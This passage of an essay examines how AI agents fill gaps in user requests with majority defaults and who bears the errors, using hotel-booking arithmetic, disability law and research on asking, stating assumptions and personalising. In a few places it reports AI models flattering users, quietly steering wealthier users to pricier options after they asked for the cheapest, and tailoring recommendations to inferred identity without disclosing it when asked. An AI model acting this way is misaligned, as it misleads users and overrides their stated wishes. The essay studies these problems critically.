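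Stone's example is a sale in which the parties forgot to set a price. American law fills the gap with a reasonable price, which in a competitive market is roughly the market price. But Stone wants courts to be cautious when one side has market power, because the usual price may reflect what that side wants. Courts should also hesitate when a deal is so unusual that it has no market price. If the parties left out the quantity, a court should usually refuse to enforce the agreement, because the right quantity depends too much on the people involved.

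These limits largely apply to agents too. The number of beds a family needs is a quantity, and what most families need is a poor guide to what this one needs. A hotel's usual cancellation terms may reflect its bargaining power more than what its guests would consider fair. But Stone's defence depends on the default being a starting point for discussion, so it supports defaults that the agent shows to the user and gives little support to silent ones. It also concerns what two parties owe each other, so it doesn't obviously apply to questions such as whether a user would like steak for dinner.

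A court may not need a general default if the rest of the contract shows what the parties meant. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Hoffman's *Contract MadLibs* explains that the questions had four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. About 465 members of the public answered correctly roughly half the time. Law students and lawyers did slightly better, and language models were right nearly 90% of the time.

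This suggests that context can make a single default unnecessary more often than lawyers have assumed. But a contract provides far more context than a request to book a weekend away. The researchers also removed terms that the parties had written down, whereas a user may never have thought about what their request leaves out. And an overall success rate doesn't show whether the models did worse on unusual deals, which a majority default would also get wrong.

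### Four standards of fairness

So far, the "best" default has meant the one with the lowest total loss. This standard counts everyone's loss equally but ignores how the losses are divided. Someone who cares about the division might want each group to bear the same loss, or the worst-off group to do as well as possible. Disability law instead requires adjustments for people a general rule doesn't suit.

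In the hotel example, neither default gives the two groups equal losses, but a lottery can. If the agent books the ground floor for each guest with probability 10/13, or about 77%, guests in both groups lose about 2.3 on average.

| | Upstairs for everyone | Ground floor for everyone | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss for each of the 70 who want a view | 0 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Expected loss for each of the 30 who want the ground floor | 10 | 0 | 2.3 |
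| Total loss | 300 | 210 | 231 |

By the standard of least total loss, the ground-floor default is best, at 210. If only 10 of the 100 guests wanted the ground floor, the upstairs default would be best by this standard, and those 10 guests would bear the entire loss.

The lottery is best for **equal loss across groups**, by definition. Of the two fixed defaults, the ground floor comes closer, with a gap of 3 per person instead of 10. Equal error rates, a common goal in research on fair algorithms, wouldn't make the losses equal. If the agent tossed a fair coin for each guest, both groups would face the same error rate, but guests who want the ground floor would lose 5 on average and the others 1.5.

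If we want the **best outcome for the worst-off**, the ground floor is again the better of the two fixed defaults, since nobody loses more than 3. Whether the lottery is better still depends on when we judge it. Before the draw, everyone expects to lose only 2.3, but afterwards about seven of the guests who want the ground floor are upstairs and have lost 10. The lottery is therefore more attractive when the agent makes the guess every week, so that good and bad luck can even out, than when it guesses for one holiday a year.

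Unlike the total, this standard doesn't depend on how small the minority is. If one guest in a million lost 10 from the upstairs default, the ground floor would still be the better default by this standard, even though nearly everyone would lose 3 from it. Few people would accept that result when only a view is at stake, though they might if the one guest's life were at stake.

**Reasonable accommodation.** Disability law generally lets an organisation keep its usual practice but requires it to adjust it for people who need something different. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer must make reasonable accommodations for a disabled worker unless they would cause undue hardship. The Act also requires businesses that serve the public to make reasonable modifications unless these would fundamentally alter what they offer. Britain's Equality Act 2010 requires reasonable adjustments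 when a practice puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage.

In the hotel example, the company could keep the upstairs default and pay to make ground-floor rooms easy to request. If this cost the company 4 for each guest who needed it and reduced that guest's loss from 10 to 2, the total would be 180 (30 × 2 + 30 × 4), less than under any of the three policies in the table. If it cost 6 per guest, the total would be 240, more than under the ground-floor default. The law might still require the adjustment, because the legal test is mainly whether the organisation can reasonably bear the cost.

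Accommodation is also the only one of the four standards that specifies who pays. American rules forbid businesses to charge disabled customers extra for required measures, and Britain's Equality Act likewise stops organisations passing on the cost of adjustments. But disabled people often still bear some of the burden of disclosing what they need. British law goes further for businesses that serve the public, requiring them to anticipate the needs of disabled people in general before any customer asks.

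The law protects only some atypical users. American employers must accommodate religious practices, such as not working on the Sabbath, but nobody has a duty to accommodate a person who lives alone and keeps receiving meal kits for four. It is unclear how far these duties apply to AI agents. American courts disagree, for example, about whether the rules for businesses that serve the public cover companies that operate only online.

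### The critics of one-size-fits-all systems

All four standards start from a default and ask who should bear its errors. Some critics object to starting from a default. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, pictures people's needs as a starburst of points on a chart. Most points cluster in the middle, and the rest are scattered far from it and from one another. A system that learns from what most people do works well for people in the middle but badly for those at the edges. They differ so much from one another that they rarely form a group large enough to win any count, even a weighted one.

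Treviranus once tested how several models built to guide self-driving vehicles would respond to a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. All of them would have driven into her. When Treviranus retested the models after training on more examples of people in wheelchairs, they gave the same result with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchairs move forwards. This is one anecdote about older models, but it shows how more data on a minority can create a new majority default within that minority.

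Treviranus proposes designing first with the people at the edges, since what works for them often helps others too. Dropped kerbs, for example, help people with pushchairs and suitcases as well as wheelchair users. An agent designed this way might check every hotel it books for step-free access, not just when someone mentions a wheelchair.

In the AI Now Institute's report *Disability, Bias, and AI* (2019), Whittaker and colleagues ask who decides what counts as normal. Disability takes many forms and can change over a person's life, so they doubt that developers can solve the problem by adding a disability category and collecting more data. Collecting that data can also expose disabled people to surveillance. On this view, dividing errors more evenly is not enough if the people who bear them have no say in what gets built.

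Advocates of *pluralistic alignment* want AI systems to reflect the variety of people's values instead of a single blend. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, describes three ways to do this. A model can present a range of reasonable answers, take on a particular perspective when a user wants it, or give each answer as often as people in some population would.

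These methods suit a chatbot better than an agent. An agent can show a user three hotels, but somebody has to pick one before it can book. In the hotel example, an agent that matched the population would book upstairs rooms for a random 70% of guests, for a total loss of 273. That is better than booking upstairs for everyone but worse than booking the ground floor for everyone, because the method accounts for how many people want each room but not how much a mistake harms them.

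Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, provide evidence that one blend of values would suit few people. They analysed descriptions of how an AI system should behave from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. People disagreed outright about how human-like a system should be and how strictly it should refuse requests.

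The researchers argue that training one model on pooled ratings loses these differences. But the figures probably overstate how much people disagree. The descriptions averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have been thinking of something else. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and the people who sorted the answers into categories agreed only moderately. Participants often distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request, which suggests that they accept defaults as long as they can override them.

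### How far the critics' case goes

Making losses equal can leave some people worse off without helping anyone. Under the ground-floor default, guests who want a view lose 3 and the others lose nothing. The hotel could close the gap by giving the others worse service until they lost 3 too. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that many methods of making algorithms fair do this by reducing performance for the better-served group.

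This is a good argument against treating equality as the only goal, but it doesn't count against the other standards or Treviranus's view. Helping the worst-off never requires making someone else worse off for no benefit, and Treviranus wants to improve systems for people at the edges rather than worsen them for people in the middle.

Defenders of majority defaults can also point out that most people are atypical in some way, as the six guesses behind the family weekend showed. So everyone gains from some defaults and loses from others, and a rule that keeps the total loss low benefits nearly everyone over time.

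Whether everyone has a reason to accept the default with the lowest total loss depends on whether people take turns being in the minority. Suppose the agent makes ten guesses like the one about the hotel room, and each guest has a 30% chance of being in the minority on each. If the agent uses the majority's values, each guest loses an average of 30. If it uses the minority's values, each loses an average of 21, so nobody has a reason to prefer the higher total. But suppose the same 30 of 100 guests are in the minority all ten times. Using the majority's values then makes each of them lose 100 and everyone else nothing, while using the minority's values makes each of the other 70 lose 30. The two groups have opposite interests, and the lower total no longer gives the group that loses a reason to accept the rule. Cultural and disabled minorities are probably closer to this second case, since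 people for whom one default is wrong tend to find that others are wrong for them too.

Finally, any default burdens someone. Giving everyone the ground floor would inconvenience 70 people out of 100, who might reasonably ask why they should be the ones to correct it. Different minorities can also need opposite things. A person with low vision may need a brightly lit room, while someone with migraines may need a dim one.

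Still, the burdens are often unequal. Someone who wanted a view can sleep on the ground floor, but a wheelchair user can't sleep in a room they can't reach. Most people can eat at a halal restaurant, while an observant Muslim may find nothing suitable at a steakhouse. When nearly everybody can use one option but not the other, there is a strong case for making the usable one the default, even if few people would choose it first.

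That claim weakens when the usable option is scarce. Hotels have a limited number of ground-floor rooms, and an agent that booked them for everyone could leave none for the guests who need them. If 10 of those 30 guests could no longer get a ground-floor room and lost 10 each, the total loss from the ground-floor default would rise from 210 to 310, and upstairs would again be the better default.

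## Can asking, remembering or personalising shift the burden?

Instead of silently using a majority default, an agent can ask the user, state what it has assumed, adapt to the user or remember earlier answers. All of these can reduce an atypical user's losses, but they also create burdens, some of which fall on the same user. Researchers have tested how often agents ask and what they do with personal information, but have hardly tested whether these approaches leave atypical users better off.

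### What a question costs

In the earlier hotel example, a silent guess was wrong for 100 of 1,000 users, who lost 4.4 each on average, or 440 in total. Suppose the agent instead asks all 1,000 users a question that takes 0.5 worth of effort to answer. If everyone answers correctly, nobody gets the wrong room, but the total loss rises from 440 to 500. The 100 atypical users now lose 0.5 each instead of an average of 4.4, while the 900 typical users, who used to lose nothing, also lose 0.5 each.

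If an uncaught mistake costs 20 instead of 10, silent guessing costs 740 and asking is better overall too. With the original costs, asking everyone is better overall when the guess is wrong for more than about 11% of users (0.5/4.4).

An agent can often ask fewer people by first checking whether the answer matters. Suppose the question is about stairs, and only 400 of the 1,000 bookings are for a room with stairs. Those 400 include all 100 bookings in which the guess would be wrong. Asking only for those 400 bookings costs 200, less than half the cost of guessing. The agent doesn't need to know anything about the user to decide whether to ask.

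Asking about all six gaps in the family weekend request would also cost each user 3. People who face six questions per booking may start clicking through them without reading, and an atypical user who does so gets the default again.

### Active choice in pension plans

In an *active choice*, there is no default and people must choose for themselves. The best evidence on how this works comes from an unplanned experiment at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, the company required new full-time employees to return a form within 30 days stating whether they wanted to join its 401(k) retirement plan. Only about 5% failed to return it. The company then switched to a telephone system, and new employees stayed out of the plan unless they called.

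*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared two groups of new employees at one company. Those hired in the first seven months of 1997 had to state on a paper form whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan. Those hired in the same months of 1998 were left out unless they enrolled by telephone. The form raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after being hired, the 1997 group was saving about as much as the 1998 group was after 30 months. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of using paper instead of a telephone.

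In their theory, active choice works better when people want very different things and tend to put off decisions, and a default works better when people know less about the matter than whoever sets it. A company can therefore do both, for example by making employees choose how much to save while preselecting the investments. An agent could likewise ask who is travelling, which the user knows, and choose the cancellation terms itself.

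Whether active choice is a good policy depends on why people keep defaults. People often act as if changing a default were very expensive. At the company studied in Goldin and Reck's *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity* (2020), the median employee acted as if it cost about $2,000. Some of that amount may reflect real effort, and the rest may reflect a mistake, such as never having thought about the choice.

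If everyone must choose, everyone bears the real part of the cost. Goldin and Reck calculate that for this company, requiring a choice is the best policy if the real part is below 8% of the total, or about $160. Above that, the best policy is the default that the fewest employees will change. They also prove that when people choose well for themselves, requiring a choice can be the best policy or the worst, depending on how much of the cost is real. Data on who keeps the default can't show how much is real, because both explanations predict the same behaviour.

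If a default is silent, though, the fact that a user kept it is no evidence that a question would have burdened them.

### When agents ask, and whether it helps

Developers can train agents to ask more questions. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in a standard test. Across both vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Some other agents asked questions at a similar rate but were much worse at judging when one was necessary.

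*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) mentions a test, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents for asking needless questions as well as for failing to ask necessary ones. It also describes a test of 285 incomplete tasks in which models used very different strategies for asking. Across this research, asking questions recovered only part of the performance that agents lost to incomplete instructions.

A question helps only if the user can answer it and the answer affects the result. *Asking What Matters* (2026) draws this distinction for programming tasks, using a simulated user. The distinction also applies to travel. A wheelchair user probably knows how wide a doorway has to be, but a son booking a room for his mother who uses a wheelchair may not.

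The largest recent experiment suggests that agents fail to ask about the gaps that matter most to atypical users. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, and wrote six incomplete versions of each, with the goal, background information or rules either vague or missing. They combined five models with four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and the information it receives, and ran every combination three times on every version, for 20,160 runs.

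When the goal was unclear, the share of tasks completed fell by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When rules were vague or missing from the instructions, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that complied with the rules fell by 73 points.

Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions. To estimate the effect of answering, they replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete instructions. They estimate that answers would let agents complete much of the unfinished work but wouldn't prevent most of the rule violations, presumably because an agent that can finish a task has little reason to stop and ask.

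A need for step-free access is a rule of this kind. The agent can book the room without knowing about it, and the problem appears only when the guest arrives. An agent may therefore ask which city the user means but never ask about stairs. The estimate is also optimistic about how much asking would help, because it is based on the assumption that one question brings out all the missing information.

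How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can therefore do a lot to change how often the agent asks.

Searching more does not replace asking the user. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the agents searched more widely, but their search terms came less from the user's words and more from what the models had learned in training. The extra searching therefore seems to have followed the models' assumptions.

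### Stating the assumption

An agent can also guess and tell the user what it guessed. Suppose that in the hotel example this raises the share of atypical users who notice a mistake in time from 70% to 90%, and that reading the statement adds 0.05 to every user's burden. The table compares this with silent guessing and the two ways of asking.

| What the agent does | Average loss for a typical user | Average loss for an atypical user | Total loss | Total if an uncaught mistake costs 20 |
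|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 0 | 4.4 | 440 | 740 |
| States its guess | 0.05 | 2.85 | 330 | 430 |
| Asks everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| Asks only if the room has stairs | 0.17 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |

With the original costs, stating the guess results in a smaller overall loss than asking everyone. But an atypical user loses more than five times as much as they would if the agent asked, because they have to read the statement, realise that it is wrong and correct it.

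A developer can ask a model to state its assumptions about a user. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models list what a user was probably like and probably wanted. In questions about personal conflicts, the models often assumed that the user wanted validation, which may help explain why they flatter people.

To check the guesses, the researchers had models rank ten possible descriptions of the user for each of 90 messages. Human raters then chose the best of those ranked first, fifth and tenth. They picked the top-ranked description more than 40% of the time, against 33% by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The raters hadn't written the messages, so they were guessing too.

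Participants also wanted objective information more often from an AI system than from a human for identical questions. Models learn largely from conversations between people, so defaults drawn from that reference population can be wrong even for users who are typical in every other way.

The assumptions a model states may not be the ones that affected its result. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence that stated assumptions do have an effect. When they adjusted the parts of a model's internal state linked to particular assumptions, its flattery mostly changed in the direction they expected. However, *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) cites work in which models adapted recommendations to a user's apparent identity and did not report this when asked. For a booking, displaying the values the agent used, such as "third floor, no lift", is probably safer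 than displaying the model's account of its reasoning.

None of these experiments tested how users react to a stated assumption, so the 90% in the example is only an illustration. Users might skim past a long list of assumptions, take the agent's guess as advice, or resent being told what sort of person they seem to be.

Carroll and colleagues report a discouraging result from a survey about retirement saving, sent to 1,503 employees who had not joined their company's plan. Within four months, 3.3% of those who answered, and so had thought about the subject, joined the plan, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't answer. People often do nothing when they can ignore a prompt, but almost everyone returned the form that required a decision.

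### Penalty defaults

A penalty default is deliberately unwelcome, so that whoever has the missing information has a reason to share it. In the classic case, the English decision *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken shaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier hadn't known that the mill couldn't run without the shaft. A customer who would lose an unusual amount from a delay therefore has a reason to tell the carrier beforehand.

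The rule is efficient because most customers don't have to explain anything, but this puts the burden of disclosure on atypical customers. An agent that assumes stairs are fine unless the user says otherwise does the same, and many users won't know they were supposed to say something.

A penalty default can also apply to everyone equally. For example, the agent could set the number of beds to zero and refuse to book until the user enters a number. Goldin and Reck treat this kind of penalty default as a form of active choice, since nobody keeps it. It works only if everyone notices the penalty. If an agent silently picked a terrible room, hoping users would object, those who didn't check would be worse off than under the majority default.

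The business may be better informed than the user. A guest knows whether they can climb stairs but not whether a hotel has them. An agent could assume that every hotel has stairs and no lift unless the hotel states otherwise. Until a hotel published its access information, it would lose bookings from guests who need step-free access, and those guests would have fewer phone calls to make. The cost would fall on hotels, including small guesthouses that are accessible but have nobody to update the website.

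### Personalising only where people differ

An agent that adapts to each user may not need to ask. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when personalising is worthwhile for a robot looking for lost objects. They surveyed 200 adults about where they kept 15 household items and how fixed each item's place was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, pillows, blankets and dish soap had the most fixed places. Phones, water bottles and notebooks moved around the most.

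Their robot combines two predictions, one from where people in general keep the item and the other from the resident's answers to a short personality questionnaire. The weight on the personal prediction is

α = (4.3 − ρ) / 0.5

where ρ is the item's average fixedness rating and α can't go below 0 or above 1. An item rated 4.3 or more gets no personalisation, an item rated 3.8 or less gets only the personal prediction, and one rated 4.05 gets half of each.

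In simulated homes, the personal prediction was correct about the room for the most mobile items 61% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the general one. For the most fixed items, the two were about equally accurate (78% and 78.4%). The combined method reduced estimated search effort by 12% for mobile items and 3.7% for fixed ones. But when people compared the two predictions without knowing which was which, most of those with a preference chose the general one, even for mobile items.

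The rule makes sense if the goal is to find most things quickly, but it switches personalisation off for the objects that the fewest people are likely to keep somewhere unusual. Someone who can't reach the bathroom sink may always keep a toothbrush by the bed. Because toothbrushes have a fixed place in most homes, the robot would always search according to other people's habits. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their personality scores leave out culture, household composition and accessibility.

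An agent's rule could also account for the harm a mistake would cause, so that the agent checks whether a guest can climb stairs even though nearly all guests can.

### Being treated as average or as a type

Personalisation often relies on what an agent infers about the group a user belongs to. This can reduce the total number of errors while creating new ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users belong to a group in which 60% want halal food, and 5% of the other 800 want it too. If the agent never chooses a halal restaurant, it is wrong for 160 people (120 in the group and 40 outside it). If it chooses one for everyone in the group and nobody else, it is wrong for 120 people (80 in the group who don't want halal food and 40 outside it who do).

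The second policy serves 120 members of the group better, but the other 80 no longer get what they want, because the agent now assumes they share their group's typical preference. Neither policy helps the 40 people outside the group who want halal food.

In *Regulating Opt-Out*, Ayres (2012) calls tailoring defaults "discrimination by another name" and adds that the effort needed to escape a default can differ between groups. At a Thai restaurant Ayres often visited, customers who weren't Asian seemed to need more words, and different ones, to get very spicy food. Ayres once insisted on very spicy food but got a moderately spicy dish, and had better luck with the Thai phrase *phet maak*.

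AI models can be hard to correct in the same way. Neplenbroek and colleagues simulated 14,000 conversations in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a group. The three models they tested inferred users' demographics from these cues, especially gender and race. When a user stated their gender at the start and then discussed hobbies associated with a different one, all three models sometimes went with the stereotype. These were small models from 2024, and the researchers could largely correct the error by adjusting the models' internal state, which an ordinary user can't do.

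### Agents that guess how much a user can pay

Income is the clearest example of what can go wrong when an agent knows a lot about its user. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 experiments on agents built on 13 models. They invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Each Alex made the same kind of neutral request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or graduate programmes.

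Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable results. The table shows the gap between wealthy and low-income users for four of the models.

| Model | Flight | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

The agent recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users, and $51 less for low-income users, than when it knew nothing about the user. This isn't necessarily harmful, since many wealthy travellers would pay for a direct flight and many people with little money would want the agent to look for a bargain. The errors fall on people who don't fit the type, such as a wealthy person who is careful with money or a low-income person whose health makes a long layover impossible.

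The harm is clearer when users state what they want. When users asked for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income users. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was about $20. The agents rarely mentioned that cheaper flights were available, so users had little reason to suspect a problem.

Stating a maximum price in dollars worked better than using the word "cheapest". It nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that an agent with a profile of the user interprets "cheapest" as cheap for someone like that user.

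Blocking agents' access to the user's finances largely eliminated the gap in flight prices. Blocking other attributes, such as employment, usually left the gap in place, and in one case the insurance gap grew by 40%. Agents could also infer wealth from emails. When they had access to the whole inbox instead of a profile, the gap in flight prices was on average a third as large. For some models, the gap was larger when the agent could open only two emails than when it could read them all, apparently because the agent opened the financial ones first.

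The experiment used invented users and emails, every user was either rich or poor, and the companies have since released newer models. It measured prices, not whether people were happy with what they got. Still, it shows that more information about a user doesn't always bring an agent closer to what the user asked for. Matz and colleagues likewise found that personalised agents could narrow a person's choices and still miss unusual tastes.

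### Remembering and user-written profiles

Memory greatly reduces the burden of asking. Suppose the 1,000 hotel guests each make ten bookings. Asking about stairs every time creates a total burden of 5,000, while asking each guest once and remembering the answer reduces it to 500. Guessing silently creates a burden of 4,400, all of it borne by the same 100 people.

The calculation leaves out how much each answer reveals about the user. A company that stores "any floor is fine" learns almost nothing about a guest, whereas "no stairs" suggests a disability. Atypical users therefore give up more privacy than typical users to get the benefits of memory. In the experiments on wealth, agents used financial emails to choose a flight, which shows how the risk could arise. Those experiments covered single requests, so nobody knows whether the effect grows as an agent's memory accumulates. Agents can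 also apply a remembered fact where it doesn't belong, as several disabled people told interviewers.

Users who write their own profiles have more control over what the agent knows. These profiles probably work best when they give instructions rather than describe the person. A price limit worked better than a general request to save money. In the tests of advice to neurodivergent users, describing a condition changed little until the researchers added instructions. An instruction such as "Book only rooms I can reach without stairs" also reveals less than a diagnosis and leaves the agent less to infer.

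Agents generally follow such rules when they have them. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, compliance was at least 73 points higher with complete instructions than with unclear rules. Those rules concerned things like which files an agent could open, so the result may not apply to a family's needs.

Writing the profile is still work, and most of it falls on atypical users, because a typical user can leave the profile blank. Companies could do part of this work by offering a checklist of common needs, so that users could tick "step-free access" without anticipating the problem themselves. Letting users take their profile to another agent would also help, since otherwise they have to write it again when they switch.

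### Reporting errors by group and severity

The share of tasks an agent completes, like its overall accuracy, can hide whether these remedies work. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, an audit that counted finished tasks would have missed nearly all the harm from unclear rules. Companies should report, for each group of users, how often the agent guesses wrong, how often users notice in time, how long corrections take and what happens when nobody catches the mistake.

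Ordinary testing won't produce these figures for small groups. If 1 user in 100 needs a step-free room, a random sample of 100 testers has a 37% chance of including nobody who does. A company needs about 100 testers from a group to estimate the agent's error rate for that group to within 10 percentage points, so it has to recruit them deliberately.

Even then, testing can't cover every combination of needs. Six yes-or-no characteristics produce 64 combinations, so testing each with 100 people would require 6,400 testers. Reporting the average loss among the worst-served 5% of testers would help, because it includes people who do badly even if their group has no name.

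Companies should also repeat each test with the same people, because a single attempt can't show whether an agent fails everyone occasionally or the same users every time. Trying again helps users only if the failures are occasional.

Invented users are useful for finding differences in treatment. Priyanshu and colleagues could trace price gaps to wealth because their invented users' other attributes were balanced, and they didn't need anyone's real emails. But an invented user can't report that a booking was humiliating or that correcting it took an afternoon. Measuring how serious errors are requires studying atypical people as they use the agent for their own errands, along with the relatives and carers who help them fix its mistakes. If the company pays these participants, it funds some of the work of finding errors that atypical users now do for free.
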